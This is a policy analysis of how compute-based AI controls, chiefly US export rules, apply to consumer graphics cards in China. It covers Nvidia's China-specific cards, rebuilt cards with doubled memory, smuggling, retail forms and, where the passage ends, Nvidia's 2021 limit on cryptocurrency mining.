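# Enforcing compute-based AI controls on distributed and modified consumer hardware

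## What compute controls count, and where consumer devices fall

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train AI models and to run them afterwards. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that determine its output. Compute is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts. Since 2022 governments have increasingly regulated AI by regulating compute. The United States restricts exports of the fastest chips and has tried to find out who rents computing power in bulk, while the European Union and California attach legal obligations to the largest training runs. These controls developed around data centres, but much capable hardware is in gaming computers, laptops and phones, whose owners can alter them and link them over the internet.

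*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the standard case for regulating compute by listing four features that data and algorithms lack: authorities can detect, withhold and measure compute, and only a few firms supply it. Each feature weakens as the hardware gets smaller and more common.

Larger computing sites are easier to detect. The largest training runs draw well over 100 megawatts, as much as some 80,000 households, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres above roughly 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. Ten megawatts corresponds to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or the combined speed of 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI server chip. Satellites cannot detect a gaming computer in a bedroom.

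Withholding depends on bottlenecks in the supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI server chips need, while three firms make the high-bandwidth memory for those server chips. Gaming cards use ordinary graphics memory and simpler packaging, so the memory and packaging bottlenecks do not apply to them. Withholding has a mixed record even for server chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025.

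Measurement is the most solid of the four, at least in theory. Training compute is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Anyone who knows the two inputs can calculate the total, but an outsider usually has to rely on the developer for them.

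### Hardware, training runs and rented access

Export rules apply to hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and again in October 2023. Its rules compare chips by a measure of speed called total processing performance, and treat data-centre chips more strictly than gaming chips. Chips are harder to control after they are sold. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes terms that require Nvidia's H200 chips to pass through a US testing laboratory on their way to China. The institute expects the effect to depend mainly on how credibly anyone can audit the chips and their users in China, where US leverage is limited.

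Compute thresholds apply to training runs, whatever hardware the developer uses. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) summarises the main ones. The EU AI Act requires safety evaluations and adversarial testing for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 starts at 10^26 FLOP and requires transparency and incident reports, with penalties of up to $1 million. The US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs to the government above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

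The same order also covered rented compute. It required US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, and it required reporting of clusters that exceed 10^20 operations per second and have network links above 100 gigabits per second. The rationale is that a customer who cannot buy restricted chips may still be able to rent them. Cloud companies are convenient intermediaries because they already record chip-hours, chip types and power draw for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that these records cover only each provider's own machines, so they exclude hardware that a user owns.

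All of these thresholds rely on developers to calculate and declare their own training compute, and on cloud companies to declare what they host. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK (which relies on voluntary testing agreements) have no independent technical means of checking whether a declared figure is accurate or whether a developer has left out a training run. California's law also relies on developers' disclosures. A large company with staff, auditors and investors has reasons to report honestly, and someone may notice if it does not. Those pressures are much weaker for an individual or a loose group of people who each own a few graphics cards.

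### What an owner can change

The hardware falls into two broad classes. A data-centre chip, such as the H100, is an AI processor for servers, with large, fast memory and fast links to neighbouring chips. A consumer card, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 or RTX 5090, is a graphics processor for games or home computers. Both do similar arithmetic, and they differ most in price and in who owns them. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a US think-tank study published before GPT-5's release, found that high-end consumer cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre chips and delivered three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar.

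Owners may be able to get around any rule that relies on the device itself for enforcement. Manufacturers can add restrictions by updating firmware, the low-level software that starts a device and runs its parts, but owners can decline to install the updates. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, cites this as one reason inspectors would need to know where chips physically are. Owners can go further by jailbreaking a device, which removes the manufacturer's restrictions on what software it will run.

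The main technical answer is attestation, in which a device sends a signed statement that identifies the device and the software it runs and can be checked remotely. The signature depends on the chip's root of trust, the part that all its other security checks rely on and that usually holds a secret key. An owner who obtains the key can sign false statements that look the same as true ones. A card that is switched off, offline or too old to support attestation sends no statement, so a regulator also has to decide how to treat cards that don't respond.

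### Legal thresholds in gaming cards

The legal thresholds are easier to picture in units of consumer hardware. An RTX 5090 does roughly 210 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That figure comes from a post by neilmovva on a programmers' forum, not from Nvidia's specification, so it is best read as approximate. Chips in training spend much of their time waiting for data, and 30% of rated speed is a common assumption. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so one card yields:

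210 × 10^12 × 0.30 × 31.5 × 10^6 ≈ 2 × 10^21 FLOP per year

Dividing a threshold by this number converts it to card-years. The table shows the results for the legal thresholds and for three well-known models, using the training figures in Rahman's paper.

| Training run or legal line | FLOP | RTX 5090 card-years |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order, biological data (revoked) | 10^23 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1,650 |
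| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 5,000 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 19,000 |
| GPT-5 (estimate) | 6.6 × 10^25 | 33,000 |
| California SB 53; 2023 US order (revoked) | 10^26 | 50,000 |

Reaching the EU threshold takes 5,000 cards running for one year, or 2,500 running for two. At neilmovva's figure of $2,000 per card, 5,000 cards cost about $10 million, not counting computers, power and networking. That is more than a hobbyist could afford but well within a mid-sized company's budget. The biological threshold was low enough to reach with fifty cards, which would fit in one room.

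The estimate depends on the card's speed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) equates 100 high-end gaming cards with 33 H100s. An H100 does a little under 10^15 16-bit operations a second, so that ratio implies about 330 trillion per card, and the estimate for the EU threshold falls to about 3,200 card-years. The order of magnitude stays the same, but a regulator writing a rule in numbers of cards would have to specify which precision counts.

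The card-year figures are closer to a minimum than to a forecast, because the larger factors they omit would mostly increase the number of cards or the time needed. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory. The parameters of a 405-billion-parameter model take 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so storing them alone would fill 26 cards, and training needs several times more memory. The cards must also exchange results constantly, and the RTX 5090 lacks the dedicated links that data-centre chips have for this. Communication is far slower over the internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second and calculates that a conventional run for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would spend 5,000 years on communication. Methods that let scattered machines exchange updates less often greatly reduce this time,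 though they waste some of the computation. Cards in one building lose less time. IAPS estimated that data-centre chips would train large models about three times as fast as consumer cards in 2025, and about five times as fast by 2035.

Compute thresholds specify a fixed amount of arithmetic, while the arithmetic needed for a given ability keeps falling. The proposed superintelligence treaty cites a historical decline of about a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 5,000 card-years now could be matched by one that takes about 185 card-years three years from now, and about 20 five years from now. The proposal concludes that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. It says that monitoring them would probably be impossible, and wrong in any case. It proposes restricting the research that drives the decline.

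### How much of the world's compute is in consumer devices

The share of compute in consumer devices is not known precisely. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues called for an estimate of how much compute people could pool from consumer cards, but did not make one. The best recent totals cover only data-centre chips. A body of work that includes Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (May 2026) puts sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's count of Nvidia chips excludes gaming cards. AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) put the total for all graphics processors and Google's AI chips at about 4 × 10^21 FLOP per second, with a range from 1.4 to 7.8 × 10^21. It did not separate homes from data centres, and the data-centre stock has grown greatly since.

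PC Gamer's *Intel says it's shipped slightly north of 100 million AI PCs* reports Intel's claim that these machines, home and office computers with circuits for AI work, can together perform roughly 4 × 10^21 operations a second. Epoch AI defines an H100-equivalent by peak 8-bit operations, and an H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 of these a second. If Intel's figure also refers to 8-bit operations, as such ratings usually do, its PCs amount to some 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of the data-centre total. This count covers only one manufacturer and excludes gaming cards. On the 16-bit figures used above, every million RTX 5090s would add about another 200,000 H100-equivalents.

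Phones could in principle far exceed both. GSMA Intelligence's *What Does Elon Musk Think About AI on Smartphones?* puts the number of phones at about 5 billion and the speed of the best phone chips at 40 trillion operations a second or more. If every phone had such a chip, the total would be about 100 million H100-equivalents, five times the data-centre stock. Most phones have slower chips, and phones also have little memory, small batteries and owners who need them for other things. The theoretical capacity of consumer devices is therefore probably at least a tenth of the data-centre total and could be several times that total, but very little of it is available for training a large model.

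People have pooled much less in practice. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak and reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Epoch AI calculates that 100 days at that rate would come to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold. Kryś and colleagues caution against reading the figure directly as AI training capacity, because protein simulation is a very different workload. The project does show that hundreds of thousands of people will lend their machines to a cause they like.

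Most proposals for verifying AI agreements leave consumer hardware out. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude it from their analysis and leave open whether it could be enough to violate an agreement. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that it should be exempt. They reason that intelligence agencies and inspectors would probably notice a state or large company using gaming cards at scale, and that a buyer who took a large fraction of the supply would stand out. Small users would get only small amounts of compute. Recalling cards already in people's homes would be impractical, so restrictions on new ones would achieve little against determined offenders.

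IAPS is more concerned about stockpiling. It judged that Chinese actors could probably acquire millions of consumer cards this decade, enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly, though not to keep up with the leading developers. Both positions still assume that consumer cards will not sustain a frontier project, and both include monitoring bulk purchases. The exemption is weakest where a modest amount of compute is enough to do harm, but a lower threshold would also have to account for consumer cards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a rule covering tens of AI chips has to ensure that nobody is secretly assembling 100 gaming cards.

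Whether a control holds on hardware that its owner can alter therefore depends on the answers to a few practical questions:

- What does the control measure: a chip's speed, its location, the arithmetic it has done, or the total that one person holds?
- Who controls the device, and can that person change the part that does the measuring or reporting?
- What happens when a device has been altered or stops answering? It may lose some function, trigger an inspection or simply drop out of the count.
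- How many devices would evasion take? One altered card may be enough to run a model that someone else has trained, while a training run above the EU threshold would need thousands.

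## The US export limit on gaming cards, and the cards rebuilt for AI servers

The main control in the US export rule of October 2022 covered only chips that had both high speed and fast links to other chips, so it did not cover gaming cards, which lacked the links. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dropped the test for links a year later, after learning that some chips outside the 2022 limits were nearly as good as the controlled ones for training AI models. Its new test covered the fastest gaming card of the time, Nvidia's RTX 4090, from 17 November 2023.

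### How the 2023 rule measures a chip

The formula for total processing performance (TPP) is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is most of what a chip does when it trains or runs a neural network. The factor of 2 follows an industry convention of counting the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed manufacturers print in their data sheets. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Including it in the formula puts different number formats on one scale, so 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800.

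Most chips support several formats, and BIS counts whichever gives the highest TPP. It ignores "sparse" speeds, which manufacturers reach by skipping zeros and which are typically double the ordinary speed. BIS uses the highest remaining speed that the manufacturer claims in its literature, so nobody has to test a chip to classify it.

BIS also added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, to stop buyers from getting around a speed limit by using more, smaller data-centre chips. Only chips with modern, non-planar transistors count towards the area. The density limits are hard to design around because a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,700 would need an area of more than 2,900 square millimetres to escape the control completely, over three times what chipmaking machines can print in one piece.

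BIS exempts chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters", such as gaming chips, from the density limits and applies only the 4,800 threshold to them. The table shows what an exporter needed to ship chips to China under the 2023 rule.

| TPP and performance density | Data-centre chip | Other chip |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Licence | Advance notice |
| TPP from 1,600 to 4,800, density of 5.92 or more | Licence | Nothing under this rule |
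| TPP from 2,400 to 4,800, density from 1.6 to 5.92 | Advance notice | Nothing under this rule |
| TPP from 1,600 to 2,400, density from 3.2 to 5.92 | Advance notice | Nothing under this rule |
| Anything lower | Nothing under this rule | Nothing under this rule |

BIS normally refuses licences for China. Advance notice is a lighter procedure under a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), which BIS created partly for consumer chips with AI capabilities. The exporter needs a written purchase order and must notify BIS before the first shipment. BIS and other agencies then have 25 days to review the notice, and the exporter receives either a confirmation number or a refusal. The exception does not cover military users or uses. It requires no notice when a card is transferred within China.

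The RTX 4090 was eligible on paper for the NAC license exception, so a shipment to China could go ahead if no agency objected, although news reports usually describe the card as banned there from November 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) reworked the exception, pairing it with another, Advanced Computing Authorized, for exports that need no notice. Nvidia chose the simpler option of making a slower card.

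### Cards designed to fit under the line

The RTX 4090 has a rated speed of 660.6 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 5,285, about 10% over the line. In December 2023 Nvidia released the RTX 4090D for China. It has the same processor design with 114 of its 128 processing blocks switched on, at the same rated clock speed, which gives:

5,285 × 114 / 128 ≈ 4,707

That is 2% under the limit, so the card could go to China without a licence or a notice. Nvidia repeated the approach with its next generation. The following figures use Nvidia's published specifications, with sparse speeds halved, and include the H100 for comparison.

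| Card | TPP | Density | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s |
| RTX 4090D | 4,707 | 7.7 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 8.9 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s |
| RTX 5090D | 4,750 | 6.3 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s |
| RTX 5090D V2 | 4,750 | 6.3 | 24 GB | 1,344 GB/s |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s |

All three China-only cards rely on the gaming exemption, because their densities in the table exceed 5.92. If Nvidia had designed or marketed the same processors for data centres, they would have needed licences even though their total processing performance is under 4,800.

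The rough figure used earlier to convert thresholds into card-years, 210 trillion 16-bit operations a second, would give the RTX 5090 a TPP of only about 3,360. That is the card's speed when it adds up its results at 32 bits, as developers often prefer for training. BIS considers only the number format of the inputs to the multiplication and uses the card's highest speed, which doubles the TPP to 6,704. The 4,800 threshold is therefore stricter than it would be if BIS used the speed a developer can expect in training.

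Owners can also exceed a card's rated performance by overclocking it, which means running it above its rated clock speed. Buyers reported overclocking the 4090D to about the speed of an ordinary 4090. Speed rises in proportion to the clock, so a 4090D reaches a TPP of 4,800 at 2% above its rated clock of 2.52 GHz and matches the 4090 at 12% above it. The reports are plausible, because 12% above the rated clock is about 2.83 GHz, which is within reach for this processor with a good cooler. Overclocking doesn't change the card's legal status, because BIS counts the performance that the manufacturer claims.

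A limit on rated speed thus controls what a manufacturer can sell, but only loosely limits how fast an owner can run a card. The limit still has some effect, because overclocking adds perhaps a tenth to a card's speed and can't switch on the missing processing blocks. Overclocking also uses more electricity and can make a card less stable over a training run that lasts weeks. For a buyer who wants thousands of cards, a 12% gain is worth having but matters much less than the number of cards.

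The rule places no limit on that number. Four 4090Ds together have a higher TPP than one H100, although they exchange data far more slowly. BIS wrote the density limits to stop this kind of substitution among data-centre chips, and then exempted gaming cards from them. The exemption is reasonable as long as data centres don't use gaming cards in large numbers.

### The RTX 5090D and an unpublished memory limit

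Nvidia introduced the RTX 5090D for China alongside the standard RTX 5090. The 5090D had the same 32 GB of memory but 29% less AI speed, which brought its TPP down to 4,750. The card met the published limits but did not stay on sale for long.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20, a data-centre chip made for China, and other chips with the same memory or link bandwidth. Accounts differ on what then happened to the 5090D. TweakTown's *AIB partners told by NVIDIA to stop selling GeForce RTX 5090D* reports that Nvidia suspended sales as a precaution while it worked out what the new restriction meant. A later TweakTown article, *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D under a 'full sales ban' in China*, reports that new US restrictions had stopped all shipments and cancelled orders. Either way, the RTX 5080 became the fastest current Nvidia gaming card officially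 on sale in China.

Nvidia's replacement, the RTX 5090D V2, followed in August 2025. It has the same TPP as the 5090D, with a quarter less memory and a quarter less memory bandwidth. Bandwidth is the rate at which the processor can read its memory. It depends on the speed of each data line and the number of lines, and Nvidia reduced the lines from 512 to 384:

28 gigabits per second × 384 lines / 8 bits per byte = 1,344 GB/s

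Press reports attribute the figure to a US limit of 1.4 terabytes per second (1,400 GB/s). The V2 is 4% below that, so Nvidia probably chose the number with some limit in mind. However, the official basis is unclear. The 2023 rule defines its limits by TPP and density and doesn't mention memory bandwidth. BIS published a bandwidth figure in January 2026, but it is 6,500 GB/s and serves a different purpose. The H20 restriction of April 2025 doesn't explain the number either, since the H20's bandwidth is about 4,000 GB/s. The government most likely gave Nvidia the 1.4 figure privately, in a letter or in discussions. If so, competitors and researchers can't check whether a particular card complies.

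Limiting bandwidth makes technical sense because a language model normally has to read all of its active parameters from memory to write each token. Dividing the bandwidth by the size of those parameters therefore gives a rough ceiling on speed for a single user. For a model that takes up 20 GB, the ceiling is about 90 tokens a second on a 5090D and 67 on a V2, a quarter lower, even though the two cards have the same TPP. A provider that serves many users at once can share each read among them, so bandwidth matters less and arithmetic speed matters more.

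Card makers can still sell cards built to run above their rated speed. Mujtaba (2026), in *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2*, describes a V2 that the Chinese manufacturer Colorful showed at a trade fair in June 2026. It is built for overclocking, with two power connectors, a very large heatsink and an extra fan on the back. Running a V2 only 1% above its rated clock speed would take it past a TPP of 4,800. Matching the standard RTX 5090 would take a 41% increase, far more than overclocking normally gives, so the V2's limit is harder to overcome by overclocking than the 4090D's.

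### China's own ban on the V2

The next restriction came from China, where customs added the V2 to a list of banned goods on 15 May 2026, according to a Financial Times report that cites a document and two people with knowledge of the matter. Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town* relays the report and notes that the card was meant for gamers and 3D artists, but that AI developers cut off from Nvidia's best data-centre chips had also been using it. The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports* adds that AI buyers could install the card in racks at scale, both to train models and to run them.

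Trade sources support the report. In Wccftech's *China Slams the Door on NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D v2*, Chinese manufacturers describe a customs notice that the card would not be cleared. Peddie, in *Second best not good enough, says China*, writes that customs notified logistics companies as well as card makers, and that the ban covers only this model. Global Trade Alert's *Government reportedly restricts the import of Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 gaming chips* (2026), an entry in a register of trade measures, lists the restriction as in force, with no revocation date.

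Colorful told Mujtaba in June that China had made no such decision and that the company was still making and selling the card. Both accounts may be partly right, because a manufacturer inside China can keep building cards from processors it already has even if customs blocks new imports. Colorful also has a commercial reason to reassure its customers. The Next Web found neither a formal customs notice nor a stated reason. The block is most likely part of Beijing's wider effort to make its AI companies buy Chinese chips, an effort that also covers data-centre products such as the H20. China is probably blocking imports of the V2, but how strictly customs enforces the block is uncertain.

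The ban stranded existing stock of the V2. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia humilié*, from the site's French edition, says Nvidia made the card only for China and could not legally sell it elsewhere. Some observers expected the stock to go directly to AI companies or to be smuggled out of the country. The article also says the retailer JD.com briefly offered the V2 on a page for "AI GPUs", then removed it once the press noticed. The listing shows that the gaming exemption is fragile, because it depends on a card's design or marketing, and a shop can change the marketing by moving the card to another web page.

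### The rules in December 2026

The 4,800 threshold still separates the RTX 4090 and 5090, which are above it, from the 4090D and 5090D V2, which are below it. The main change has been in which countries and companies the controls cover.

Since November 2023 the licence requirement has also applied to companies headquartered in China when they buy through offices elsewhere. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 moved part of this requirement into a worldwide licensing system. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the new system, which left exporters unsure whether the older requirement still applied. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS has since confirmed that it does.

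The US loosened its licence policy for China in January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s case by case. The H200, the data-centre chip that prompted the change, has a TPP more than three times the 4,800 line. An RTX 5090 is also well below both limits, so an exporter could in theory apply to sell it in China.

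The conditions are poorly suited to gaming cards. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test samples from each shipment, and the customer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Total shipments to China may not exceed half of what US customers have received. The policy covers only exports from the United States, but most gaming cards are assembled in Asia, and applications to ship from other countries still face a presumption of denial. An RTX 5090 therefore probably has no practical route to a licence, although a data-centre chip with more than twice its TPP does.

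BIS tightened its export controls again on 19 November 2026, in a rule mainly about remote access to chips in foreign data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule restores the earlier licence requirements for groups of countries that include China, and extends them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. Buyers headquartered in the US are exempt in those five countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with a narrower exemption.

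The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. Holland & Knight list two licence exceptions that are removed with it, and NAC is not one of them. The notice procedure for gaming cards may therefore still exist, but BIS has not clarified its status.

The new countries matter for gaming cards as well as server chips. Hardwareluxx's *Kein Export, keine Ausnahme* reports that US prosecutors brought charges in October 2026 over about $300 million of Nvidia hardware, including RTX 4090s and 5090s, that allegedly reached China through Malaysia and Singapore.

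### Cards rebuilt for servers

Gaming cards are awkward to use in servers. An RTX 4090 is so thick that a server designed for eight professional cards holds about half as many. Its fans blow hot air around inside the case, which suits a desktop computer but not a packed rack. It also has only 24 GB of memory, less than many AI models need.

Workshops in China remove these obstacles. They move the processor, and often the memory, from a gaming card to a slimmer server-style board whose cooler pushes hot air out the back. Many also double the memory from 24 GB to 48 GB. The finished card resembles a professional product. Nvidia's own RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation card with the same processor design as the 4090 and 48 GB of memory, had a list price of $6,800. Buyers on English-language forums have mentioned paying roughly $3,000 to $4,000 for a rebuilt 4090 with as much memory.

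The best evidence that this trade exists is first-hand reporting by GamersNexus. *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), the written version of its video investigation, describes a trip of about three weeks through Hong Kong, mainland China and Taiwan, with more than 12 hours of recorded interviews. The reporters met repairers who salvage processors from dead boards and pair them with more memory than Nvidia's own versions have. GamersNexus distinguishes these repairers from smugglers. They run ordinary repair shops that sometimes work on export-controlled cards, and they consider the work routine.

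The investigation also linked the workshops to suppliers abroad. One person in the United States was buying graphics cards, stripping them and sending only the processors to Chinese companies, in violation of US export law. A bare processor is smaller and less conspicuous than a complete card. A buyer in the western United States tested second-hand cards on equipment installed in a car.

The number of cards the workshops rebuild is much less certain. The most specific figure in circulation is that one factory converted about 4,000 cards in December 2023, the month after the RTX 4090 came under US export control. Hardware news sites repeated the figure, but no public customs or company record supports it. A factory has reason to exaggerate its output to attract customers, but also to hide it because the goods are restricted.

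Even if the figure is accurate, it is small compared with the trade in smuggled server chips. An RTX 4090 has about a third of the rated speed of an H100, so a factory rebuilding 4,000 a month would produce about 16,000 H100-equivalents in a year. Epoch AI's lowest estimate for the chips smuggled into China through 2025 is 290,000, or 18 times as many. Ten such factories would make the trade significant, and nobody has published a reliable count. The comparison also overstates what rebuilding adds, because many of the processors were already in China and could do AI work in their original form.

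Workshops have moved on to newer cards. Tom's Hardware mentions reports that Chinese companies were having 5090D V2 cards rebuilt with 48 GB for AI work. This would undo the cut in capacity, one of two cuts Nvidia made to the 5090D's memory, and give the card 50% more memory than the standard RTX 5090. The reports don't give the number of cards rebuilt, but rebuilding a V2 with 48 GB is a small step from doing the same with a 4090.

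In September 2025, hardware sites showed what they described as a prototype RTX 5090 with 128 GB of memory, at an asking price of $13,200. There is reason to doubt this claim. The largest suitable memory chips on general sale at the time held 3 GB each, and the RTX 5090's processor supports at most 32 chips, for a total of 96 GB. Nvidia's own top workstation card of that generation also has 96 GB. A 128 GB card would have needed 4 GB chips, which were not yet in normal supply. Someone may have obtained early samples, but a picture and a price are weak evidence that buyers could order the card.

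### What rebuilding changes

Rebuilding a card greatly changes its memory and packaging but leaves the processor unchanged. The table compares an ordinary RTX 4090D with one rebuilt to have 48 GB of memory. The last row covers the 405-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier, whose parameters take up 810 GB.

| | Ordinary 4090D | Rebuilt 4090D |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 4,707 | 4,707 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,008 GB/s | 1,008 GB/s |
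| Memory | 24 GB | 48 GB |
| Cards in a server made for eight | about 4 | 8 |
| Memory per server | about 96 GB | 384 GB |
| Cards needed to hold the model | 34 | 17 |

Doubling a card's memory helps most with running models, because one card can then hold a model that would otherwise need two, avoiding the slow exchange of data between them. In training, the extra memory lets each card handle larger pieces of work, which reduces waiting. A large training run would still need the same amount of arithmetic, and the processors are no faster.

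A server with eight rebuilt 4090Ds has the rated speed of about 2.4 H100s and twice their memory. It is unbalanced for training a frontier model, but useful for a company that wants to adapt an existing model or serve it to customers. BIS wrote the density limits to keep data-centre machines assembled from many smaller chips out of China, and this server is quite close to that description.

Rebuilding a gaming card for servers changes neither its TPP nor its performance density, because both describe the processor. If a manufacturer had designed the card for servers, its density of 7.7 would have put it in the strictest category. BIS could argue that a workshop turns a card into a data-centre product by rebuilding and advertising it for servers. That argument would be hard to apply, because the legal exporter sold a gaming card to a distributor and the workshop is in a country whose authorities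 have no interest in enforcing US limits.

A limit on memory would not solve the problem by itself. In data-centre chips such as the H200, the memory is in the same package as the processor, and replacing it is far beyond a repair shop's abilities. A gaming card's memory consists of separate chips on the board, so the V2's cut from 32 GB to 24 GB lasts only until someone finds it worthwhile to reverse. The cut in bandwidth is probably harder to reverse, since adding memory chips doesn't by itself give the processor more data lines, and nothing in the reports suggests that workshops have restored the missing ones.

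The sample tests that BIS introduced in January 2026 have a similar weakness. Laboratories check a chip's speed, memory bandwidth, links and built-in memory before it leaves the United States. The tests can catch an exporter who misdescribes a product, but they can't detect changes made to it afterwards.

### Identifying a rebuilt card

Inspectors usually can't use a card's serial number to trace a processor that a workshop has moved to a new board, because the number is printed on the old board or cooler. Nvidia's driver software can read a permanent identifier from the processor itself, which, according to Nvidia's documentation, doesn't match any label on the board. An inspector who could run software on a rebuilt card might learn which processor it contains. To find out where that processor was first sold, the inspector would also need a record linking the identifier to the original card,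 and there is no public evidence that retailers keep such records.

Some shops have begun to record who buys these cards. Tom's Hardware's *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge* describes a customer in California who bought a computer with an RTX 5090 in autumn 2026. The shop asked for photo identification, contact details, and who would actually use the computer, where it would be installed and for what purpose. It also asked for a promise that the card would stay in the United States. Another customer reported a similar but longer form at a different retailer. According to Hardwareluxx, no law requires these forms. They follow BIS recommendations from 2025 that sellers of advanced hardware record who will use it and for what.

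Hardwareluxx writes that the serial number makes an exported card traceable, but Tom's Hardware points out that the shop's form doesn't include it. If the shop's sales system stores the number separately, an investigator could connect an intact card to its buyer, but probably not a rebuilt one. The form may still deter people who buy a card to resell it at a profit, and prosecutors could later use a false statement on it as evidence. The only penalty listed on the form is that the shop may refuse or reverse the sale.

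Retail forms also target the wrong cards for much of this trade. Nvidia's partners legally sold large numbers of the 4090D and the V2 in China, so a Chinese company can have them rebuilt without smuggling anything. Records of those sales could at most show how many processors entered the country, and that total would become less reliable over time. Repairers reuse processors from dead boards, so a register that removed broken cards from its count would miss some processors that are back in service.

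In principle, firmware offers a better chance of detection. Nvidia never made a 4090D with 48 GB, so any card that reports this combination must have been altered. Nvidia could program its drivers to recognise impossible combinations and then either report the card over the internet or refuse to run. No one has published a test of whether such a check would work on the rebuilt cards in circulation. Those cards run with Nvidia's drivers today, which suggests that Nvidia either doesn't check for this or chooses not to act on it.

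Owners could avoid a new check by keeping an older driver or disconnecting the server from the internet, so the check would mostly affect people who need current software. It might also disable cards that their owners had repaired for innocent reasons. Nvidia has restricted gaming cards before, when it tried in 2021 to make them unattractive for mining cryptocurrency.

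## Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, 2021 to 2022

In February 2021 Nvidia began selling gaming cards that mined Ethereum, then the second-largest cryptocurrency, at about half speed but ran everything else at full speed. This limit is the nearest precedent for a rule that restricts what a consumer card may compute.

To mine Ethereum, a graphics card made guesses and checked each one with a hash function, a calculation that turns any input into a scrambled number. Miners earned coins roughly in proportion to their guesses per second, measured in millions of hashes per second (MH/s). High coin prices made gaming cards profitable to run around the clock, and miners bought so many that gamers struggled to find any. Nvidia announced its response in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021), a week before the RTX 3060 went on sale. The new card would limit Ethereum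 mining, and Nvidia would sell separate mining cards without display outputs.

Miners had little reason to buy the separate mining cards instead of gaming cards. According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, the fastest mining card would reach 86 MH/s at 320 watts, while an RTX 3080 gaming card reached 98 MH/s at 224 watts. Nvidia's plan therefore depended mostly on the limit.

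### How the limiter worked

The limiter was partly in the driver, the software through which an operating system controls the card. The driver checked for specific attributes of Ethereum's mining algorithm and slowed the card when it found them. Nvidia did not publish the attributes, but Ethereum mining used the card in a way that games rarely do for hours at a time. The card continuously read small pieces of a table several gigabytes in size, at unpredictable places, and did little arithmetic on them.

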